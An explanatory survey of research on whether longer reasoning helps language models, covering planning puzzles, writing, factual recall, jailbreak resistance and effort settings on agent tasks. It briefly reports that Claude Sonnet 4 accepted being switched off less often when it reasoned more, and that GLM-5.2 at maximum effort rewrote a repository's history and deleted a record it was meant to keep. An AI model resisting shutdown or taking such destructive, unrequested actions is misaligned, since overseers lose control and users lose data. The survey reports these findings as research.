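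The larger Blocksworld problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. Its use of reasoning tokens levelled off as the plans got longer, much as it did on ZebraLogic. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited o1-preview's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

The researchers also made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27% of these as impossible and returned an empty plan, without explanation, for another 19%. For the remaining 54%, it wrote a full plan that could not work. When the problems were written with random strings in place of ordinary words, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

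o1-preview solved many more planning problems when an outside program checked its plans. Valmeekam and colleagues had the program test each plan and return any errors to o1-preview, which then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The model's success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% on the larger Blocksworld problems, from 12.7% to 43.6% on Sokoban, and from 10% to 65% on a set of travel itineraries. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the main Blocksworld and Logistics sets in a fraction of a second each.

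### Does reasoning collapse on larger puzzles?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not o1, on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

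"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of varying size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, even when the other models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the largest puzzles, every model scored zero.

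The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, then fewer as they approached the point of failure, although most were well below their 64,000-token limit. This decline was strongest in o3-mini. Giving the models a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, but listing them for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the solver must ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models received zero for failing to find one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles and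 gives the general rule that, when k is less than 4, a boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was small, and the models may have memorized the program, which is a standard textbook exercise. Still, the result suggests that they could give the method and had trouble only with writing out tens of thousands of moves.

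In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result held because the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes less than 3,000 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255. Lawsen accepts that performance collapses before answers reach the token limit, and suggests that models cut long answers short, as some outputs state. That can explain why a list of moves is incomplete, but it doesn't explain a wrong move near the beginning.

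A small, constant error rate per move could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, its chance of completing m moves without an error is p^m.

| Disks | Moves | No errors, if 99% of moves are right | No errors, if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
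| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can fall from 73% to 8% between five and eight disks even if the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that random token sampling causes the errors, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they turned the randomness off. But a model can also make mistakes without random sampling.

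A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the failures. Models often failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and some went wrong by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that this puzzle is rarer in the training data. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

### Planning in 2026

Newer models can write much longer plans without an error. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Disguised versions of the tasks used random strings.

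| Solver | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (chat model) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed in early 2025 therefore did not come from a fixed limit on how many correct steps a language model can write.

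Disguising the tasks also hurts GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than it hurt o1-preview. With random strings, o1-preview solved 62% fewer Blocksworld tasks, while on these harder tasks GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and Gemini 6% fewer. Gemini used more reasoning tokens on the disguised versions and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. In four of the eight kinds of task, its reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle behind the random strings, so memory may have helped. Its reasoning never showed this in the other four, where Gemini still solved 134 disguised tasks, compared with 141 ordinary ones.

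Gemini's lead over the conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, was uneven. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one group, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 15 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest one. They also typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

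## What do extra tokens do for writing, factual recall and other everyday requests?

Unlike the tests described so far, many everyday requests, such as writing a wedding speech or a cover letter, have no correct answer that a program can check. For requests like these, OpenAI asked people which model's response they preferred.

### Which responses did people prefer?

OpenAI gave o1-preview and GPT-4o the same difficult, open-ended prompts from a wide range of fields. Human trainers saw the two responses without the models' names and voted for the better one. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some tasks that mainly involve language. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview did not suit every use.

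o1-preview's long reasoning brought no clear benefit in personal writing or editing. Epoch AI describes the model's improvement over GPT-4o in both as minimal. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, voters preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. OpenAI showed the win rates in a chart but did not discuss them in the text or say how many people voted, so it is hard to tell a narrow loss from a tie.

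Public votes were more favorable to o1-preview. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and choose one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that o1-preview took first place in every category there, though with just under 3,000 votes, far fewer than the established models. Scale AI also ranked o1-preview first for following instructions precisely, on 1,054 prompts that included brainstorming, text generation and help with studying. It came first in Scale's Spanish test too, ahead of GPT-4o.

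These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. A model can rank first by a small margin, and a response can follow every instruction and still be dull. Arena voters also favoured o1-preview most strongly for mathematics, programming and complex prompts. None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the reasoning tokens from that of o1-preview's other training.

### Fiction and photographs

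Epoch AI searched its collection of benchmark results for tasks on which reasoning models do no better than chat models. It paired each reasoning model with the chat model it was probably built from, such as o1 with GPT-4o, and compared the two groups' average scores on each benchmark. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

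The reasoning models gained unusually little on two benchmarks. In GeoBench, a model guesses the latitude and longitude where a photo was taken. In Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, a model has to write creative, coherent and engaging fiction.

The 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning makes no difference in ordinary use. Benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and Epoch AI warns that reasoning models do best on this kind of task. A collection with as many writing tasks as mathematics tests might give a very different figure.

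### Asking chat models to reason

Sprague and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, when they surveyed published results and ran their own tests on chat models prompted to work in steps. In the published results, logical reasoning gained an average of 6.9 points, less than mathematics or symbol manipulation but far more than the remaining categories. In their own tests, working in steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

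One of the commonsense questions asks where on a river a person could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and a model has no intermediate results to write down before reaching it. On GSM8K, where nearly every problem involves several calculations, the largest gain was 66.9 points.

Most of these tests were multiple choice, so Sprague and colleagues also tried BiGGen Bench, which requires free-form responses. They had each model plan its response before writing it, then removed the plan and had GPT-4o-mini score the rest from 1 to 5. Planning only slightly increased the share of responses that scored 4 or more, even though some of the prompts involve mathematics.

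Small gains like these may not come from the extra tokens. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This instruction raised scores in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the justification came too late to change the answer. Most gains on tests of general knowledge and reasoning were between 0.1 and 3.2 points.

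The wording of the prompt could therefore explain all of the 0.7-point average gain that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. It cannot explain the gains in mathematics, because the instruction added no more than 2.2 points on GSM8K for any of the ten open models that Sin and colleagues tested.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Switching a single model's reasoning, or thinking mode, on and off gives a fairer test. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, did this for sentiment analysis, where a model reads a text and labels the feeling it expresses. They chose three tasks:

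- deciding whether a film review is positive or negative
- placing a product review on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive
- choosing one of 27 emotions for a social media post

The table averages Huang and Wang's results for seven models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The results are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and wrongly assigned labels and have a maximum of 100. Huang and Wang ran each test without examples and with 5 to 50 labelled examples in the prompt. The third column uses each model's best score across these settings.

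| Task | No examples, thinking off → on | Best setting, thinking off → on | Slowdown from thinking, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 96.7 → 97.1 | 97.9 → 97.5 | 2.5 to 12 times |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | 73.3 → 73.8 | 82.8 → 80.2 | 1.8 to 20 times |
| Emotions, 27 labels | 32.5 → 36.7 | 38.3 → 41.7 | 5.3 to 26 times |

Thinking hardly changed the scores on film reviews, where there was little room to improve. On product reviews, the average change was small when the prompt included no examples, but results for individual models ranged from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2. The emotion task was the only one on which most models gained more than one point.

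On that task, labelled examples helped more than thinking did. Adding examples with thinking off raised the average emotion score by 5.9 points, while thinking without examples raised it by 4.3. The 5.9-point figure slightly overstates the benefit of examples because it uses each model's best setting. But examples only add input for the model to read, whereas thinking made one model, Magistral, 54 times slower in its best emotion run.

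The evidence that reasoning harms simple sentiment analysis is weak. Huang and Wang conclude that it lowers scores by up to 19.9 points, but that figure comes from comparing two separate models on film reviews, DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Both scored 99.3 when the prompt included examples. In the seven models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, the largest loss on film reviews without examples was 0.9 points.

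Extra reasoning could plausibly make models worse at judging whether a review is positive. When a review was clearly positive, models often looked for minor complaints as they reasoned, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict because of them. Weighing small cues this way is more useful for telling disappointment from sadness.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three open models some of the answers from each of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, then asked the models to predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Reasoning changed each model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average.

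Reasoning did help two of the models predict which participants would give higher answers than others. Kinzinger and Hartmann measured this by the correlation between predicted and real answers across participants, which rose by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4 but was practically unchanged for Ministral 3. Reasoning also slowed the models down, by a factor of 21 for Qwen 3, 5 for Gemma 4 and 3 for Ministral 3. The researchers had to use separately trained reasoning versions of Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, so training may explain some of the difference for those two models.

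### Counting letters and spotting palindromes

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes questions about spelling hard. Gemma 4 received the word "undeclared" as three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared", and counted 11 letters instead of 10. Writing out the letters should help, since each one then appears separately in the text.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. When models counted the letters in English words without thinking, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking, it fell only from 100% to 75%. Some models ran in only one of the two modes, so the figures partly compare different models.

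Results for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, come from a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking on and off. With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, thinking lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6%. Nearly all the extra errors were real palindromes that the model rejected. It recognised 91% of real palindromes without thinking and 77% with it.

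Gemma 4 scored about the same in both modes on palindromes and three other easy tasks. Larni and colleagues suspect that when a model can already do a task almost perfectly, a chain of thought mainly adds chances to make mistakes. This explanation fits Qwen's results with four examples, but not its results without examples, where Qwen also started above 90% and still improved.

### Can reasoning help a model remember?

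Experiments from 2026 show that thinking for longer can help a model recall a fact. Noam Brown has said that it doesn't, and o1's small gains on knowledge tests fit his remark.

In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on short factual questions, with reasoning on and off and without a search engine. In SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two question sets, about 90% of questions ask for a single fact and need no chain of deductions. Reasoning still raised accuracy for every model on both sets. The gains often grew when the models had up to 100 attempts, and Qwen's chance of producing at least one correct answer nearly doubled on SimpleQA-Verified.

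To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer after this filler.

| Question set | Reasoning off | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. The filler gives the model more positions in the text at which to compute before answering, but it cannot carry results from the model's last layers back to its first, because its wording is fixed in advance. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

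Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that writing dots in place of reasoning did not help. They tested this on arithmetic, where a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, and on models without training in long reasoning. Either difference could explain why filler helped in the newer experiment.

Real reasoning worked better than filler, and Gekhman and colleagues traced much of the remaining gain to related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. For example, a model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club might first recall that the club was in Manchester, which makes it easier to think of Oasis. When the researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off, most of the gain remained.

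The recalled facts can also be false. The researchers checked each one with a model that could search the web, and found that reasoning with false facts ended in wrong answers substantially more often. Difficult questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy also improved when the researchers chose among several attempts at the same question and favoured those without false facts.

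### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

Reasoning can only help a model remember what it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often a wrong answer comes from a missing fact and how often from a failure to retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each one in two ways:

1. They gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, with reasoning off, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If it usually succeeded at either, they counted the fact as stored.
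2. They asked four questions without the passage. Two asked about the fact in the same direction as the article, and two in reverse. The model had to get each question right more than half the time for the fact to count as known.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

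These failures look more common than they would in conversation because the definition of knowing a fact is strict. A model that can say where Oasis played its first gig but cannot name the band from the venue fails on that fact. Many of the recovered facts may therefore be ones the model could already recall in one direction.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models had no particular trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from a list of answers. This may partly explain why o1 gained so little on MMLU. Its multiple-choice format supplies the answer that a model would otherwise have to retrieve, so reasoning helps less. Neither study of recall included o1, so the size of its gain on recall is unknown.

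### Safety tests

o1-preview improved greatly on one kind of test that has little to do with mathematics or programming. OpenAI measured how safely it responded to harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. It also measured how often the model answered harmless requests that merely look suspicious.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
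| Safe responses to standard harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe responses to jailbreaks and difficult cases | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected from people | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT, a published jailbreak test | 22.0% | 84.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, OpenAI's own set | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 92.4% | 97.6% |

On the jailbreaks and difficult cases, o1-preview gave 77% fewer unsafe responses than GPT-4o, which is similar to the full o1's reduction in wrong answers in contest mathematics. It also answered more of the harmless requests, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more often.

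Extra tokens could plausibly help a model resist jailbreaks, which often disguise what the user wants. A model that first works out what the user is really asking for is more likely to notice the disguise. OpenAI argues that reasoning about safety rules is also more robust in unfamiliar situations than other approaches.

But OpenAI had also taught o1-preview its written policies and how to reason about them. A chat model trained as thoroughly on those policies might have improved too. The published scores do not include o1-preview with its reasoning switched off, so they cannot show whether it would have. They do show that large gains are possible outside technical subjects, at least when developers train a model to reason about the task.

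### Why do the gains fall where they do?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for when reasoning helps. It may help when a task requires many steps that depend on one another, when training can reward correct answers, or when the model already has the information it needs. The table applies these explanations to several tasks. Some entries are judgement calls, such as whether a photo contains enough clues to tell where it was taken.

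| Task | Many dependent steps? | Easy to check? | Information available? | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | yes | yes | yes | large gain |
| Recalling a single fact | no | yes | usually | clear gain |
| Positive or negative film review | no | yes | yes | almost none |
| Locating a photo | sometimes | yes | partly | almost none |
| Writing fiction | not in the same sense | no | yes | almost none |
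| Finding text by character position | yes | yes | yes | scores stay near zero |

**Dependent steps** fit the broad pattern best. They explain the large gains in mathematics and logic puzzles and why a written chain helps even a chat model, but not why repeating "Let me think." helps a model remember a fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, questions that need reasoning or several steps gained no more than the rest, although there were too few for a precise comparison. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, working in steps did not improve overall results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several connected facts.

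The last row of the table also fits this explanation poorly. Larni and colleagues gave models a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions, such as the 1,000th and the 1,020th. The task requires a long series of simple counting steps, yet the best model got only 6.75% right with thinking on, and no other complete test with four examples exceeded 0.5%. Small errors may add up over so many steps, as they may have in the Tower of Hanoi.

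Checkable answers matter because reinforcement learning depends on rewarding good ones. Developers can automatically mark millions of mathematics answers, but they can't do the same for short stories. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that this difference matters. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction did not help reasoning models on the MATH benchmark, perhaps because their training had already rewarded good reasoning in mathematics.

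Reasoning models did not do notably better at locating photos, though this logic suggests they should, since a program can easily measure the distance between a guess and the true location. Epoch AI suggests that developers put less effort into this task than into mathematics, and that weak image understanding may limit the models. But reasoning models did do notably better on VPCT, another benchmark that relies on images. They also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. There, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a chat model that has a reputation for good writing and that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

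Rewards also cannot explain why chat models without o1's kind of training already gained most in mathematics when researchers prompted them to reason. Reinforcement learning seems to have enlarged an existing advantage.

**Missing knowledge** limits the benefit of extra reasoning more firmly. If a model never stored a fact and cannot deduce it from others, it can only keep guessing. Extra reasoning also often fails to fix a misread picture, because later steps build on the mistake.

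This explanation doesn't fit film reviews and fiction, where the model has all the information it needs and still gains almost nothing from extra reasoning. It is also easy to apply too widely, because a wrong answer may come from a fact that the model has stored but cannot retrieve. The survey experiment is a clearer case of missing information. When Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the models all of each person's earlier answers instead of only basic demographic details, accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, far more than reasoning added.

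## Does a model do better on the same problem when it thinks longer?

OpenAI's chart for o1 shows average accuracy on a whole exam rising with test-time compute. The average can rise even if extra reasoning makes some right answers wrong, as long as it corrects more wrong ones, so the chart doesn't show what happens on any one problem.

Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't settle the question either, because models write more on hard problems, where they also make more mistakes. Across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, *OckBench* (2025) found that token use generally rose as the success rate fell. The invented figures below show how misleading such a comparison can be.

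| Problem | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens, 90% right | 2,000 tokens, 95% right |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens, 20% right | 20,000 tokens, 40% right |

Doubling the reasoning improves accuracy on both problems. But with the answers to both pooled, those of up to 2,000 tokens would be right about 93% of the time and those of 10,000 or more only 30%.

On the mathematics problems in *MathConstruct* (2025), o1-mini's accuracy fell steadily as its output grew. Differences in difficulty may explain this result, because the comparison does not adjust for them. Wu and colleagues found that o1's right and wrong answers were of similar length within each benchmark, but that comparison does not adjust for difficulty either, since a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems.

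Researchers have two ways around this. They can compare several answers to the same problem, or they can control how long the model reasons.

### Several answers to one problem

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, tested QwQ, LIMO and several versions of DeepSeek-R1, all open models that followed o1's example. Each model answered every question five times. The study ranked the five answers to each question by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

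The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but they were not consistently more accurate, and on the harder mathematics sets they were sometimes less accurate. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones were shorter on average. This held for every model on all four benchmarks, and the difference in length was largest for the weaker models.

The extra reasoning may be a result of the errors rather than their cause. The longer answers in this study contained more self-corrections, such as "Wait", which suggests that the models had run into trouble.

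Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, offer the same explanation for a similar result. They resampled their own model's answer to each problem until it fell below a length limit, which took an average of 655 tries per problem at the strictest limit. Accuracy was higher with stricter limits. On one problem they inspected, the short answer went straight to the right method, while the longer one backtracked a lot.

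*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest for answers at or just below that average, and lower for shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easy questions or on those the model almost never solved.

Even if length is only a sign that the model is struggling, it can help pick out good answers. Zeng and colleagues devised a majority vote that favours common, short answers, and it clearly beat an ordinary majority vote.

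### Making a model stop or continue

To find out whether extra reasoning itself helps, researchers have to change how long the model reasons. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with s1-32B, which they made by training an open chat model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Their method, called budget forcing, can shorten or lengthen the reasoning. To shorten it, they insert the marker that normally ends it, so the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, they block that marker and add the word "Wait".

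In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", misses one and tries to finish with the answer 2. After "Wait", it rereads the question, recounts the letters and finds all three.

On the 2024 AIME problems, repeatedly preventing the model from ending its reasoning and adding "Wait" raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. There were only 30 problems, so the model went from 15 correct answers to 17. Accuracy leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

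| Text added each time | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ending not blocked) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Making the model continue twice with the word "Wait" helped it solve one more problem on AIME and four more on GPQA Diamond, but no more on MATH-500. Forcing it to continue without a word that prompts it to reconsider hurt its results overall.

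s1's published curve still rises steeply, but Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the rise comes from cutting the reasoning short. Wu imposed length limits on four models, two of which had no training on long chains of reasoning. Accuracy rose in all four as the limit was relaxed. A problem that needs 3,000 tokens will usually defeat a model that has to stop at 2,000, so a strict limit lowers the score and a looser one restores it. Relaxing the limit can't take a model beyond its normal performance.

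Adding "Wait" to make a model think longer could in principle improve its results, but the effects were erratic in Wu's tests. After one "Wait", s1 solved a problem it had missed. After a second, it got that problem wrong again but solved a different one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed at 77.8% and kept the same answer about 98% of the time. Two chat models gained 2 to 3 percentage points after two rounds.

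Zeng and colleagues had models revise their own answers to AIME problems over 40 rounds. QwQ and the smallest R1 model steadily got worse, while three others improved at first and then fluctuated. The models corrected fewer than 10% of their wrong answers.

Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy and chain-of-thought length increased together during reinforcement learning. That comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because training was also changing the model. The length limits do show that models need much of their usual reasoning, at least on some problems. Part of o1's curve could also reflect limits on reasoning the model needed, since OpenAI did not explain how it varied the compute.

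### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that adds nothing to an answer or makes it worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Some of the underlying studies compare answers that happened to be long or short, so part of the fall may be due to bad starts that led to both longer reasoning and wrong answers.

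In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a project based largely in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Gema, Hägele and colleagues set out to build tasks that models do worse on when they reason for longer. They tested each task in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning, using the low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models. In the other, they let the models reason freely and ranked five answers by length. The first method gives better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors.

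One task is to say how many fruits you have when you have an apple and an orange. The question also includes irrelevant mathematics or computer code, but the answer is always two. With the mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned more. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

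The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the version with distracting mathematics and rose with effort on the version with distracting code. It had more trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better on these questions when the researchers added irrelevant material, probably because this made the birthday problem harder to recognise.

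In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned only a little, it relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of real students to the prompt largely fixed this.

On logic grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers when they reasoned freely. When the researchers set o3's reasoning effort, the changes in its accuracy were mostly within the margin of error, and on the largest grids its accuracy rose with effort. So there is only weak evidence that extra reasoning harms o3 on these puzzles.

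Gema and colleagues looked for cases where longer reasoning hurts, but accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. They also asked models about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) gives stronger evidence that longer thinking doesn't always help o3. It found that o3's accuracy dropped substantially at higher effort on HiToM, a test of what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. It also found that an open model, Qwen3-8B, did better with a limit of 1,500 reasoning tokens than with either unlimited reasoning or none. The best limit varied with the model and the test, so it would be hard to choose one in advance.

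### Eight models at different effort settings

The fullest recent comparison is by Sun and colleagues, who tested eight models and varied only the reasoning effort. On AIME 2026, seven of the eight scored higher at their top setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning on. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96.3% to 95.3%.

Results were less regular on Terminal-Bench, the set of 89 command-line tasks. The table leaves out GLM-5.2, which has no low setting.

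| Model | Low | High | Top setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

Six of these seven models solved more tasks at the top setting than at low. But each of the eight models in the study failed some tasks at its top setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to the next setting, xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

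That fall could easily be chance, since each task had only one run per setting and an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. If a task has a 50% chance of success at both settings, the model has a one in four chance of solving it at the lower setting and failing at the higher one. GPT-5.6-sol's outcome changed on thirteen tasks. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as the observed eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

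As a check, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model lost at least one task each time effort increased. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But they found that losses were about as common as expected by chance. A user who pays for more effort may therefore get a failure where a cheaper run would have succeeded, but these results don't show that the extra effort caused the failure.

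The extra cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the top setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was usually smaller. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such tasks rose 2.5-fold from low to xhigh. In agent tasks, more effort means more steps and more reasoning at each step, and the model has to process its growing history again every time. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low and 28.4 at xhigh.

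*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort settings on two software projects, although the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one of them. The model already had full marks at the default setting, so the test could not show any benefit from more effort.

Some of the additional steps were checks. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it made about twice as many checks at the highest. But checking failed to catch some mistakes. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, it did more checking at maximum effort but rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that it was supposed to keep. Its lower-effort run passed.

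### Starting low and trying again

No single setting was best for every task, so Sun and colleagues looked for a way to choose one for each task. Asking the model to pick its own effort level from the task description worked no better overall than picking at random. They got better results with a simpler policy of starting at the lowest reasoning setting, checking the result, and retrying once at the highest setting if it was wrong.

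Let c_L and c_H be the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt, and p the share of tasks solved at low effort. If failed tasks cost no more than average to retry, the policy costs

c_L + (1 − p) × c_H

per task. This is less than c_H when p is greater than c_L / c_H. If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much, it pays for itself by succeeding more than a quarter of the time. In practice the threshold is higher, because the tasks left for the second attempt tend to be harder and more expensive.

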